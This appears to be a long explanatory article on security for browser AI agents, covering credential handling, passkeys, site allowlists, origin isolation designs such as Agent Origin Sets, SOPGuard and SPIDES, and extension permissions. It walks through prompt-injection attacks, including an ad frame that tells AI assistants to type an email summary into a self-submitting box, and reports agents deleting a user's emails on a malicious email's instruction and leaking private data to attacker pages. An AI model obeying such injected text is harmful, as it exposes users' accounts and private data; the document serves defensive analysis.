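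1Password had already tried this approach with cloud browsers. In October 2025, it offered early access to a feature for Browserbase, which runs browsers for other developers' agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *1Password tackles AI credential risks with new Secure Agentic Autofill integration* (2025). After a person approved a request, their device sent the password over an encrypted connection to the 1Password extension in the remote browser, according to TechRadar's *1Password might just have a solution to the password security problem*. Encryption protects the password in transit, but the remote browser still has to enter it into a web page, so the user has to trust the computer running that browser.

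### Google Password Manager in Chrome

Chrome asks the user to confirm before an agent signs in with its built-in password manager. According to Parker, the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. If the paper shop had ended the user's session, Gemini could ask to use the saved login, and Chrome would wait for the user's approval.

Under Chrome's design, a misled agent can't browse the user's saved passwords or use one without a confirmation, which gives the user a chance to notice an unexpected sign-in, as with 1Password. Parker doesn't explain what Gemini can read while Chrome fills in the form, whereas 1Password specifies that Claude stops reading the page until the password is gone.

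Neither a takeover nor this confirmation protects accounts that are already signed in, which in someone's everyday Chrome may include both the shop and the mailbox.

### Passkeys and cloud browsers

A cloud browser can accept a password from anywhere, but a passkey normally has to come from a device that holds the private key. That device might be the user's laptop, with the key stored in its security hardware. A security key or phone can supply a passkey to another computer over USB, Bluetooth or a similar short-range connection, but these connections don't reach a browser in a distant data centre.

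Many password managers copy passkeys between a user's devices, but a cloud browser isn't automatically one of those devices. In Google's system, Chrome has to register each device before synced passkeys can be used on it. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, found that registration creates keys in the device's security hardware that let Google's servers recognise the device later. Signing in to a Google account from an unfamiliar browser would not by itself make the passkeys available.

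Giordano, a co-founder of Notte, which sells cloud browsers for agents, calls agents and passkeys "incompatible by design" today in *What are passkeys for AI agents?*, noting that an agent can't supply a fingerprint or easily enrol a new device. These obstacles apply to an agent working alone. Amazon's WorkSpaces Secure Browser, a remote browser for people, forwards the passkey request to the user's own computer, where the user can respond with Touch ID or a security key (AWS's *Using WebAuthn redirection in remote browser sessions*). A provider could offer something similar for agents if the user were available to unlock the passkey.

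Giordano recommends two ways around the problem. One is to have the agent use a password and a second factor, if the site still accepts them. This will often work because passkeys remain a secondary sign-in option, even though more people are using them (McConvey, *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability*, 2026). However, the password must stay active, so an attacker who tricks the user into revealing it and a code can get into the account without the passkey.

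In the other method, the user signs in once in the cloud browser and keeps the cookies for later tasks. This works until the site asks for the passkey again. A scheduled order would then have to wait for the user, as it would for a CAPTCHA.

Some newer cloud browsers can hold a passkey for the agent in virtual security hardware, but Giordano describes such browsers as rare. The W3C standard allows a passkey's private key to be stored on a server. Dashlane, another password manager, has been working on letting agents use passkeys through confidential computing, in which protected hardware hides data from the server's operator. 1Password for Claude doesn't support passkeys.

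### Unlocking a passkey for a local agent

An agent on the user's own computer can benefit from the user's passkey without holding it. Suppose the paper agent clicks "Sign in with a passkey" in the user's Chrome. The computer prompts the user for a fingerprint. Once the user provides it, the shop signs them in and the agent continues the order.

ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI has since closed, let users sign in with passkeys. According to Corbado, a company that sells passkey software, these could be stored on the computer, in 1Password or, from November 2025, in Apple's iCloud Keychain. Users could also connect a security key or scan a QR code with a phone.

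Signing in with a passkey protects the user better than filling in a password, because the page contains no secret for the agent to copy and a script on the page can't steal the private key. The user also can't weaken the check of the site's address by editing a saved one. But they can still approve a sign-in they don't understand, especially if an agent has caused several prompts that day. Passkeys also don't prevent attacks that use the real site, and an attacker may only need the agent to sign in to the user's actual bank.

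### When the agent can read the codes

A second factor helps because an attacker who steals a password usually doesn't also have the user's phone or mailbox. But an agent that can read the mailbox can give an attacker the sign-in codes sent there, as happened in Brave's attack on Comet.

Giving one agent access to both a password and the codes sent to a phone can remove much of the protection that the second factor provides. Suppose, for example, that an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing the password and an independent 2% chance of getting into the phone. The chance of getting both is 0.02%. If the attacker instead has a 1% chance of getting both by misleading the agent, the account is 50 times as likely to be breached.

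Password managers can supply only some sign-in codes. 1Password for Claude can fill in codes that it generates from a secret in the user's vault, but not codes that a shop sends by email. The user has to type an emailed code or let the agent open the message. If the user won't be there to type it, giving the agent access to the mailbox is the easy choice, but it puts the user's other accounts at risk.

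Keeping a code generator in the same vault as the password also makes the two somewhat less separate, because one approval can release both. The agent still can't see either of them or approve the request itself. For an important account, a passkey or a code generator on a separate phone protects the user better than an emailed code. For the paper shop, occasionally typing a code by hand takes little effort and keeps the agent out of the mailbox.

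### Standards for agent sign-in

Companies have released agent sign-in products before agreeing on a common standard. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, started a working group on agent authentication in April 2026. The working group's chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and the identity company Okta, according to FIDO Alliance (2026).

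The group wants users to be able to let an agent sign in without handing over their credentials, and to withdraw that permission later. It is also looking for ways to distinguish the user's actions from the agent's. These are aims for a future standard, and FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the work as still in development.

| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| W3C Web Authentication, Level 3 | Finished standard, August 25, 2026 |
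| W3C Web Authentication, Level 4 | First public draft, September 15, 2026 |
| FIDO agent authentication | In development by a working group |
| FIDO agent payments | In development, using designs from Google and Mastercard as a starting point |
| 1Password for Claude | Released product, not a shared standard |

The new W3C draft still defines the authorization gesture as a physical action by the user. It is a first draft published for public review, which doesn't mean W3C endorses it. Supporting passkeys today therefore doesn't by itself give a website a standard way to recognise an agent or assign it a separate login.

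### Whether an agent should have its own credential

When an agent signs in to an online shop with a customer's password, filled in by 1Password, the shop's records show that the customer signed in. An agent with its own credential could instead identify itself to the shop as software acting for that customer, and the customer could cancel its access without changing their own password.

In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues that each agent should have a separate, lasting identity that others can verify, limits set by the user, and permission that the user can withdraw. If an agent ordered ten boxes of paper, the shop could then check which agent had placed the order and what the customer had authorised.

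In *AI Agents Authentication*, a guide from Corbado, Delitz (2025) instead proposes that only the user uses the passkey. The user signs in, then gives the agent a temporary token with limited rights. This would be an OAuth token, which an ordinary shop's web pages usually don't accept in place of a session cookie.

1Password combines the two approaches. In its new service, an agent proves its identity to 1Password with its own key, but signs in to the shop with the user's password. 1Password can therefore tell two agents apart even though the shop can't. In a separate article, 1Password argues that closely supervised agents have different requirements from those that act independently.

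The case for letting agents borrow the user's login is largely practical. A password manager can fill in an existing login form, while every site that wants to accept separate credentials for agents has to make changes, which Giordano expects to take a few years. A separate credential would also need its own protection, because if an agent could use it at any hour without the user, someone who broke into the provider's servers might be able to use it too.

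Borrowing the user's login is reasonable for one supervised paper order. Separate credentials make more sense for an agent that orders every week while the user is away, because the user needs a clear record and a reliable way to end its access. But separate credentials alone wouldn't make the agent less dangerous. If the shop gave them all the customer's rights, a misled agent could still spend just as much.

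### The session after sign-in

The sign-in methods differ in how well they protect the login, but at an ordinary shop they all lead to the same kind of session. In W3C's description of a passkey sign-in, the server checks the signature and then does whatever it normally does after a successful login, such as setting authentication cookies. The cookie gives the agent the same rights whether the user typed a password, approved a request in 1Password or unlocked a passkey.

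Some companies working on the new standards recognise this problem. Nate Soffio of Prove Identity, a FIDO member, said in the April announcement that "trust in agents can't be built on one-time checks at delegation". A user who approves a login to the paper shop can't know from the prompt whether the agent will later choose one box or ten.

The session can also last much longer than the approval that opened it. 1Password's extension deletes its copy of an approved login when the agent finishes the task or the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest. The shop's cookie could last two weeks if the shop keeps people signed in that long. Disconnecting 1Password from Claude stops future sign-ins through 1Password, but the user still has to sign out of the shop to end Claude's existing session.

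## Allowed sites, blocked categories and permission by site

If a shop's login cookie lasts two weeks, the agent can return to the account in any task during that time unless something keeps it off the site. Vendors restrict access with allowlists, which limit the agent to the listed sites, and blocklists, which bar it from certain sites, often whole categories such as adult content. The agent can open some other sites only after asking the user.

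The vendor usually chooses the categories, because few users would write out a list of every bank. In a company, an administrator can add an allowlist or blocklist that employees can't override. Users decide about individual sites, generally by answering a prompt when the agent tries to open one. To order the printer paper, the user would allow the office-supplies shop and could block their webmail, which the task doesn't need.

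### Where the check happens

The agent's own software makes these checks before it opens or clicks on a page, without involving the shop or the bank. The developer sshh12 worked out the steps in Claude's extension by reading its code (*Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*, 2026).

When Claude tries to open a page, the extension sends the domain to Anthropic's server, which returns a category. Most restrictions depend on that category. The extension may open the page freely, replace it with a notice that the site is blocked, or ask the user every time without offering an "always allow" button. The server can also report that the user's organisation has blocked the site. The extension keeps each answer for five minutes, so a change on the server reaches users within minutes.

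The extension then checks the permissions the user has granted, which it stores by domain. Each permission covers a single action or lasts until the user revokes it. Before each click or keystroke, the extension confirms that the tab is still on the same domain. Otherwise, a page could pass the permission check and then switch the tab to another site just before Claude clicked.

None of these steps requires the language model to recognise a dangerous site. But the extension enforces the server's answer, so software that takes control of the extension might get around the check, as LayerX got around Claude's approval prompts.

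Google checks addresses against its list of sensitive sites inside Chrome, while the check for ChatGPT's cloud browser happens on OpenAI's servers.

### Current rules in three products

| Product | Vendor's rule | User's choices | Where the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Blocks adult and pirated-content sites; asks before financial sites | Allow one action, allow all actions on the site, or refuse | In the extension, using a category from Anthropic's server |
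| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Asks before each new site by default | Always ask, auto approve or always allow, with exceptions for individual sites | In OpenAI's service |
| Gemini in Chrome | Asks before listed sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services | Approve or refuse each request | In Chrome |

With "auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address of a new site and asks the user only if it seems unsafe. This could catch a strange address that imitates the paper shop's. It is less likely to catch a form an attacker has created on a well-known document service, because the address belongs to a respectable company. With "always allow", ChatGPT can use every site, and OpenAI recommends against this setting.

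A user's decision about one site overrides the general setting. Someone who blocks their webmail can therefore choose "auto approve" for everything else without giving the cloud browser access to their email. Payments need a separate confirmation, even on allowed sites.

Claude in Chrome's settings list the sites where the user has chosen "always allow", and the user can revoke each permission there. Anthropic warns that Claude may take unintended actions anywhere on those sites.

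In Claude's older side panel, the user approves a plan that names the sites for a task. Zenity Labs tested these plans soon after Anthropic released the extension to all paying subscribers in December 2025. The user asked Claude to summarise a page and approved a simple plan, but Claude also opened Wikipedia, which the plan had not mentioned. The visit was harmless and involved no attacker, but because Claude could open an unlisted site by mistake, the plan was not a dependable barrier against an attacker either. According to Anthropic's current guide, Claude uses only the sites in the approved plan and has to ask before adding another. The newer panel has no such plan, so the user learns which sites a task involves only as it proceeds.

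### Administrators' lists

Anthropic added administrator lists on December 18, 2025 (Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*). One list now covers both the Chrome extension and the browser inside the Claude desktop app. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page loads with a warning banner and Claude's tools switched off, but the employee can still work on the page by hand (Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*).

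Anthropic recommends starting with a short allowlist and expanding it over time. It applies the strictest default to organisations that have turned on its settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Their administrators have to switch the extension on, and Claude still can't open any site until they allow specific ones or change the default.

OpenAI offers finer rules for Codex when it works in the desktop app's browser or through the Chrome extension. An administrator can block all sites by default and allow particular origins. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* also describes separate permissions for uploading files, downloading them and using the browser's developer tools. A company could let the agent download invoices from a supplier's site but not upload files to it. That would stop a misled agent from attaching a confidential file, but it could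 still type the file's contents into a form.

If two site rules conflict, the one that blocks the site applies. Administrators can also limit an employee's approval to the agent's work on one message or to the whole conversation, and can prevent employees from saving permanent approvals.

Administrators can make mistakes when setting up these controls. An administrator might block webmail for the whole company, then write a separate policy for the sales team. If the sales policy is set to "Stops after match", the software skips the policies below it, including the company-wide one, so the webmail block may no longer apply to the sales team. Codex can also operate desktop applications, which have their own list. An administrator who blocks a website would probably also need to keep Codex from opening it by operating another browser as a desktop application.

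### Anthropic's rule for financial sites

Anthropic has relaxed its block on financial services. When it began testing the extension with 1,000 users in August 2025, it blocked them along with adult and pirated content, according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Around the end of that year, its safety page still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked. A copy of the help pages posted by thedavidyoungblood, in *CLAUDE-in-CHROME_MONOfile_LLMs-txt_CopyPasta_DOCS.md*, has the old wording.

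By July 2026, travis.media was describing a looser rule that let Claude use financial sites with the user's explicit permission. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's safety page gives the same rule and lists only adult and pirated content as blocked categories.

Another Anthropic help page, *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*, contradicts this. On December 5, 2026, it still listed banking, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the default blocked categories. The same sentence appears in a copy from about a year earlier, so Anthropic probably forgot to change it when it updated the rest of the page. The November safety page has the newer wording, so users should expect Claude to ask before opening their bank's site.

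The change isn't in Anthropic's release notes for 2026. In the code that sshh12 read, the server sets each domain's category, so Anthropic could have moved banks from "blocked" to "ask every time" without updating the extension.

Better defences are one possible reason for the change, since a block on banks was easier to justify when other defences did little. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a test with attacks written by professional testers. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded without extra safeguards, and 16.7% succeeded with the best safeguards from November 2025. With the safeguards Anthropic had by the extension's general release in summer 2026, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% did against Fable 5.

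The block also prevented useful work. An agent has to open a bank's site to match invoices with payments or collect statements for a tax return. Anthropic clearly sees demand for help with money. According to its release notes, on November 5, 2026, it began testing a feature that lets users in the United States link their bank, credit card and investment accounts to Claude and ask questions about their spending. Anthropic still blocks adult and pirated-content sites, but few paying customers are likely to need an agent to visit those.

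This is one company's decision, but every vendor has a commercial reason to replace a block with a prompt, because the accounts that most need protection are often the ones where an agent would save the most time. The user then has to notice when a request is wrong, and approval fatigue makes that less likely, as SiliconANGLE (2025) warned when the pilot began. Anthropic still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, even though a user can now give it access to one with a click.

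### What site lists miss

A site list can't let an agent read an old order but block it from changing the delivery address, because both happen on the shop's site. In the code that sshh12 examined, Claude's extension has separate permissions for reading, clicking and typing, but the click permission covers both "Buy again" and "Delete address". OpenAI's administrator rules apply to a whole origin, so they can't separate these actions either.

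A permitted site can also contain text from strangers. Before its 2025 pilot, Anthropic tested Claude on an inbox containing a malicious email that appeared to come from the user's employer. The email asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic's later safeguards stopped this attack, but an allowlist containing only the mail site would not have, because Claude never left that site.

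Anthropic tells users to avoid sites with content from unknown sources. Taken literally, this advice would rule out any shop with customer reviews and any mailbox that accepts messages from strangers. A user who follows it can't use the agent for many of the tasks Anthropic advertises.

Categories have gaps too, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has probably not captured every site in its blocked categories. If a list of financial sites covers 98% of banks, most customers get a prompt on every visit, but those whose small credit union is missing never get one and may assume the site is safe. Other sites carry the same risk but fall outside the category, such as the office-supplies shop, where an agent can spend money with the saved card.

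Webmail is the largest gap. Vendors seldom put it in a blocked category, despite the danger of password resets, because email is one of the main uses of a browser agent. In September 2025, Anthropic gave Claude built-in knowledge of how to navigate Gmail, and its product page advertises using the extension to clear out promotional emails and gather background for meetings from email threads. Google doesn't name webmail among its examples of sensitive sites, and ChatGPT's default prompt is the same for a mailbox as for any other new site.

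Blocking an agent from a bank's site protects the account less if the agent can still read the user's email. A misled agent could send a password-reset link to an attacker, who could open it on another computer. If the bank required no further proof of identity, the attacker could then get into the account.

### Why lists are still useful

Lists work best when an attack has to move from one site to another. If an allowlist had limited Comet to Reddit in Brave's demonstration, the agent might still have obeyed the malicious comment, but it couldn't have collected the code from Gmail. An allowlist could also have kept Hossen's agent off the site where it pressed "Approve access".

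An attacker who tries a thousand different messages may eventually find one that misleads the model. Even then, the model's attempt to open a blocked site will fail if the list is correct and the software enforces it.

Lists are also easier to check than a model's judgement. An administrator can read a list of ten permitted sites and know where the agent can go. If the agent needs an eleventh, it stops with a clear reason, and the administrator can decide whether to add the site. When a classifier blocks an action, the reason may be much harder to find.

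An allowlist suits the paper order, where the user already knows which shop the agent needs, but not a search for the cheapest paper, where the user wants the agent to find shops they haven't used before. If the agent visits 12 of them, "always ask" could produce 12 prompts about unfamiliar addresses, and the user would have little basis for refusing any of them. For tasks like this, the software would have to choose suitable sites as the agent works.

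## Limiting which web origins an agent can read and act on

Software that decides which sites an agent can use during a task has to control both what the agent reads and where it can then click or type. The same-origin policy doesn't cover this, because it restricts only scripts. The agent keeps the text it reads in its interaction history, the record the model works from, and can type that text into a different site several steps later.

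Users often want an agent to copy information from one site to another, such as a tracking number from an email into a courier's website. But an agent can copy a sign-in code or a home address in the same way, and the browser handles all of it as ordinary typing.

### How an embedded frame can leak an email

A frame, or iframe, is a part of a web page that displays another page, often from a different origin. Many advertisements work this way. When the origins differ, the same-origin policy stops scripts in either page from reading the other's content, even though the user sees both pages together.

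Suppose the user's webmail shows an ad in a frame. The ad contains a text box that submits itself, along with a line of text telling AI assistants to put a summary of the whole page in the box. The attack then takes five steps:

1. The user asks the agent to summarise the open email.
2. The agent reads the email and the ad together.
3. It treats the line in the ad as part of its instructions.
4. It types a summary of the email into the ad's text box.
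5. The box submits the summary to the attacker's server.

The ad's own script could not have read the email. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) also describes the reverse attack, in which a malicious page embeds a page from the user's bank. This attack is harder today because many sensitive sites block other sites from embedding them, or don't receive the user's cookies when embedded.

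An agent can leak data from a frame into the page around it even when no attacker is involved. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, to summarise a page and write the summary in a text box on that page. The page contained a frame with private information from another origin, and the agent copied some of that information into the text box in every run. When the agent instead visited the two origins' pages one after the other, with no malicious text on either, it leaked nothing.

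### The University of Washington tests

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026, and tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode. They built pages about a person named Alice. The main page said she liked cats, and a frame from another origin said she liked horses, so an agent that mentioned horses had read the frame.

| Product | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types when the user asks | Obeyed instructions on a test page |
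|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, in auto browse | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
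| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A "no" means the agent failed or refused in repeated attempts, not that the software made the action impossible. Firefox had the clearest technical limit because it sent the model only the main page's text, in a prompt the user could read.

Atlas in agent mode and Claude could also read a password that the page displayed as dots. Only Claude could run its own JavaScript, including inside frames from other origins, so a successful injection could have changed those pages directly. In an April FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly cautioned against using Claude's extension for this reason.

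The researchers carried out the full data theft on Atlas, using a simple prompt injection on their own test pages. A page stole text from a frame inside it, and a frame stole text from the page around it. Gemini, Claude and Comet met the conditions for the same attack because they could read frames and type, but they refused the researchers' simple injections. Resistance to prompt injection was the only barrier the study found in these products.

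Agents that remember past chats can also mix up information from different sites. A fake bank page could give a false phone number, and the agent might repeat it weeks later when the user asks how to call the bank. This can happen even if the page gives the agent no instructions.

Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, according to the University of Washington.

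OpenAI reasonably criticized the evidence, but later tests by Wang and colleagues weaken its objection. The agents they tested first handled private data on one page, such as a bank or pharmacy account, then opened a second page containing malicious text. Atlas copied the private data into the second page in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet did so in 92 of 150 when running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacks worked almost every time when the attacker controlled the whole second page, as with a Google Form. The researchers used imitations of real sites and made only three attempts for each pair.

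Some of the products have changed since the Washington tests. OpenAI has closed Atlas. Google launched auto browse on January 28, while the tests were under way, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). The researchers ran Claude in "Act without asking" mode, whereas the newer side panel automatically reviews each action by default. That review may block a leak, but it doesn't stop Claude from reading a frame's text. It is unclear whether Comet still reads frames from other origins.

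### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to AI agents. Google had published a design of this kind a month earlier. Parker calls it Agent Origin Sets, and the full version works roughly as follows:

1. The planner, which is the model that reads pages and chooses actions, proposes origins for the user's task.
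2. A gating function decides which of them are relevant. It makes some read-only and others read-writable, which means that the agent can also click and type there.
3. Chrome gives the planner content only from these origins. It withholds frames from any other origin, such as an ad network.
4. The planner proposes an action. It can click or type only on a read-writable origin.
5. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If the Critic rejects it, the planner has to find another way, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.
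6. If the agent is about to open a new origin, a variant of the Critic checks its relevance before the page loads. Chrome makes the same check when a page tries to move the tab to a new origin by itself.

Pages that the user has explicitly shared with the agent are also available to the planner.

Chrome also has a fixed rule that allows addresses written by the model only if they are known and public. Without this rule, a misled agent could leak an email by putting its text in an address such as `https://collector.example/?text=...` and opening it. The attacker's server would receive the text as soon as Chrome requested the page.

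The gating function, like the Critic, receives no web content. This protects the Critic from malicious text but also limits what it can catch. It could reject an attempt to open the mailbox while the agent is ordering paper, but it might approve "Add to basket" even if the agent had picked the wrong paper.

### What Google has shipped

Parker wrote in December 2025 that Chrome's first version of this design tracked only the read-writable set. A month or two later, the Washington tests found that Gemini could read frames from other origins, so Chrome was not yet withholding all of them.

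*Future Mode Part 2*, a Google post from August (Berschadski, 2026), describes the Critic as part of auto browse. It also says Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the task, but does not mention a separate read-only set.

Code from Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, shows the order of the checks in more detail. Before the agent's tab opens a new address, Chrome first applies any rules set by the user's employer, then Google's list of allowed and blocked addresses. It lets the agent move freely within an origin. If the address belongs to another origin, Chrome compares it with the list of sensitive sites and asks the user about any match, unless the user has already approved that origin during the task.

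For a new origin that isn't sensitive, Chrome can ask Google's server or the user whether to continue. This step is off in Chromium's default settings, so the agent proceeds without asking. Chromium's comments also describe a trial setting in which Chrome asks the server but only records the answer. The tool for hiding frames in screenshots is part of a feature that is also off by default.

These defaults don't show which settings users have, because Google can change them remotely. Google may also judge which origins are relevant on its servers before sending instructions to the browser, since Chromium's code can accept a ready-made list of writable origins. The public evidence shows that Chrome checks sensitive sites and tracks writable origins, but not that the read-only set has reached users.

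### A recipe, a grocery shop and a mailbox

Suppose a user reading a lasagne recipe asks the agent to add the ingredients to their basket at a grocery shop. They are signed in to the shop, and their mailbox is open in another tab. In the full design, Chrome should make the recipe site read-only and the shop read-writable, and keep the mailbox out of both sets.

| Malicious text | What it tells the agent to do | Result with full origin sets |
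|---|---|---|
| Comment on the recipe | Copy a sign-in code from the mailbox | Stopped, because the agent can't read the mailbox |
| Ad in a frame on the recipe page | Anything | Stopped, because Chrome withholds the frame |
| Comment on the recipe | Send the user's address to an unknown site | Stopped if the gating function rejects the site |
| Comment on the recipe | Post the user's address under the recipe | Stopped, because the recipe site is read-only |
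| Comment on the recipe | Add a $60 bottle of olive oil to the basket | Allowed by the origin sets |
| Product review at the shop | Post the user's address in a public review there | Allowed by the origin sets |

The Critic might still stop the last two, but that depends on a model's judgement. Preventing them reliably would require limits on what the agent can do within the shop.

The three sites in the example need three levels of access, but without a read-only set, a single set can provide only two. Putting the recipe site in the set would let the agent post there, and making sites outside the set readable would let it read the mailbox.

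The limits give less protection if the user instead asks for "the recipe my sister emailed me", because the agent then needs to read the mailbox. An attacker could send an email instructing the agent to copy another message into the shop's delivery notes. Most attackers could never see those notes, but an outside seller who fills orders through the shop might.

An agent can reveal what it has read without copying any of it. If it learns from an email that the user has a nut allergy, it may choose only nut-free products, and the shop could guess that the user has an allergy. *AgentTell* (2026) measured such leaks across 9,760 sessions with six models. The tests used no malicious text, the sites never asked for the secret directly, and the same-origin policy remained intact. Limiting which origins an agent can access can't prevent such a leak when the task needs both sites.

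### Tracking where data came from

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which labels data with its origin instead of choosing a set of sites for each task. When the agent reads the recipe, SOPGuard labels the text with the recipe site's origin, and the label carries over to any shopping list the agent writes from that text. If the agent then tries to type the list into the grocery shop, the origins don't match, so the user has to approve the transfer.

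In the researchers' own tests, SOPGuard stopped every unauthorised transfer between origins. The agent completed tasks about as well as before and took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. But SOPGuard would interrupt the lasagne task to ask about a transfer the user had requested, and it would not ask before the agent posted the user's address in a review on the same shop's site.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary. The SPIDES system labels individual parts of a page. One label records whether the text is trusted, and another lists who may receive it. For example, a shop would mark its product names as trusted and customers' reviews as untrusted.

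Let *R* be the set of permitted recipients for everything that may have influenced what the agent is about to type, and let *o* be the origin of the page where it will type. SPIDES allows the typing without approval if either condition holds:

- *o* ∈ *R*, so the receiving site has permission to see the information; or
- no untrusted text has influenced the action.

For a private email, *R* might contain only the user and the mail site. If a malicious message has influenced the agent, the agent can't type the email into a shopping site without approval, because that site is not in *R*. If no untrusted text has influenced the agent, SPIDES treats the transfer as part of the user's task and allows it. Clicks are riskier because they can place orders, so on any site where the user may have an account, SPIDES always requires that no untrusted text has influenced them.

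SPIDES replaces untrusted text with a placeholder such as `[var_2]` so that the text doesn't influence everything the agent does. A second model, which can't use the browser, can extract the ingredients from an untrusted recipe and store them behind another placeholder. The agent can pass this list to the user without seeing it, but it can't type the hidden list into a shop's search box, so it has to reveal the list before it can shop for the ingredients. SPIDES then treats the agent as influenced by untrusted text, and the user must approve every later click at the shop.

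Zverev and colleagues tested the system on 28 imitation websites with 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving information between origins. They also tested UCM, an earlier system that hides text written by a site's users but doesn't control where private data goes.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | User approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | Fewer than SPIDES with at least two of five models | 0.22 per completed task |
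| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | Fewer than SPIDES with every model | None |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% | 1.84 per completed task |

The attack rates describe a worst case, because the researchers let the attacker decide what a model would do next whenever it read untrusted text. SOPGuard did badly because many of the attacks stayed within one origin, a case its own benchmark had not tested.

With two of the five models, SPIDES completed more tasks than any other system tested, including an unprotected agent. This was partly because SPIDES hid passwords from Claude Opus 5.5, which prevented some of the refusals that occurred when the model could see them. With the other three models, the unprotected agent or SOPGuard completed the most tasks.

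The 0% result also depends on the researchers' assumption that the user always recognises an unsafe request, which is unlikely for someone who approves prompts out of habit. Websites must add the labels too, because SPIDES trusts any unlabelled text on a site the user has listed as trusted. If the grocery shop forgot to label its reviews, a malicious review could influence the agent as though the shop had written it.

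Other systems derive limits from the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes Conseca, which writes a policy from information the developer has designated as trusted, and DRIFT, which plans a sequence of permitted actions and can revise it. For browsers, ceLLMate checks each request before it leaves the computer, using the website's own list of what its requests do. It would block a request to change the user's password during a grocery order. But as Zverev and colleagues point out, ceLLMate does not track whether malicious text influenced a permitted request, so an attacker could still change what the agent buys.

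### Who decides which sites are relevant

These systems differ in who decides what to allow. Chrome uses a model to judge relevance, SOPGuard asks the user about each transfer, and SPIDES relies on the user's list of trusted sites and the labels from their operators. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Google has not made clear how Chrome determines relevance or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

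Chrome's gating function is harder to mislead because it doesn't receive page content, but it also lacks useful information as a result. Suppose the recipe calls for an unusual flour and links to the only mill that sells it. The planner can read this and propose the mill's site, but a comment could mislead it into proposing an attacker's site with an equally plausible name. The gating function has to distinguish the two sites without access to the recipe.

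Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that can inform a decision from the authority to make it. The recipe is good evidence that the mill is relevant, but it doesn't give the agent authority to spend the user's money there. A cautious browser could let the agent read the mill's site but ask the user before the agent clicks or types.

The gating function causes problems whether it wrongly approves an origin or wrongly rejects one. If it wrongly rejects 2% of the origins that tasks need, and a task needs ten, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. Many users would find that too disruptive and switch to a browser with looser limits.

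Such errors are more likely on large websites because they often use several origins. A shop might have its catalogue at `www.shop.example` and its payment page at `checkout.shop.example`. Chromium's code includes an option to treat both as one site when deciding about new addresses, which would avoid some needless checks. But this option would also admit any other address under the shop's domain, possibly including one where customers publish their own pages.

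The harm from wrongly admitting an origin depends on what the agent can do there. During the printer-paper order, wrongly admitting the user's mailbox would let a misled agent read password-reset links for the user's other accounts, whereas if the shop's payment page were wrongly rejected, the user would have to finish the checkout.

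## What browser extension permissions show about agent access

Long before browser agents existed, Google had to decide which websites Chrome extensions could access. Like many agents, extensions work inside the user's signed-in sessions, where they block ads, compare prices and fill in forms. By 2018, the Chrome Web Store had more than 180,000 extensions, and nearly half of Chrome's desktop users had at least one in use, according to the Chromium Blog's *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* (2018).

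### How an extension gets access

Every extension has a manifest, a file in which the developer lists the access it needs. Google's *Declare permissions* describes separate entries for browser features and for websites. An imaginary extension that adds a reorder button to the office-supplies shop might have this manifest:

```
{
  "name": "Paper Reorder",
  "version": "1.0",
  "manifest_version": 3,
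  "permissions": ["storage"],
  "host_permissions": ["https://shop.example/*"],
  "optional_host_permissions": ["https://*/*"]
}
```

The `host_permissions` line gives the extension access to every page at `https://shop.example`. The pattern `https://*/*` would instead give it access to every encrypted website. On a matching site, an extension can insert scripts that read and change the page. With further permissions, it can also alter network requests and read cookies, including those that `HttpOnly` hides from the page's own scripts. Such an extension could copy a session cookie and send it elsewhere.

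Chrome shows warnings for the more powerful permissions when the user installs the extension. It warns again if an update changes the list of sites.

The last line of the manifest covers sites the extension can request later. Paper Reorder could start with access to one shop and request a second only when the user wanted to compare prices there. Google's *Permission warnings* advises developers to require only the permissions an extension's main function needs and make the rest optional.

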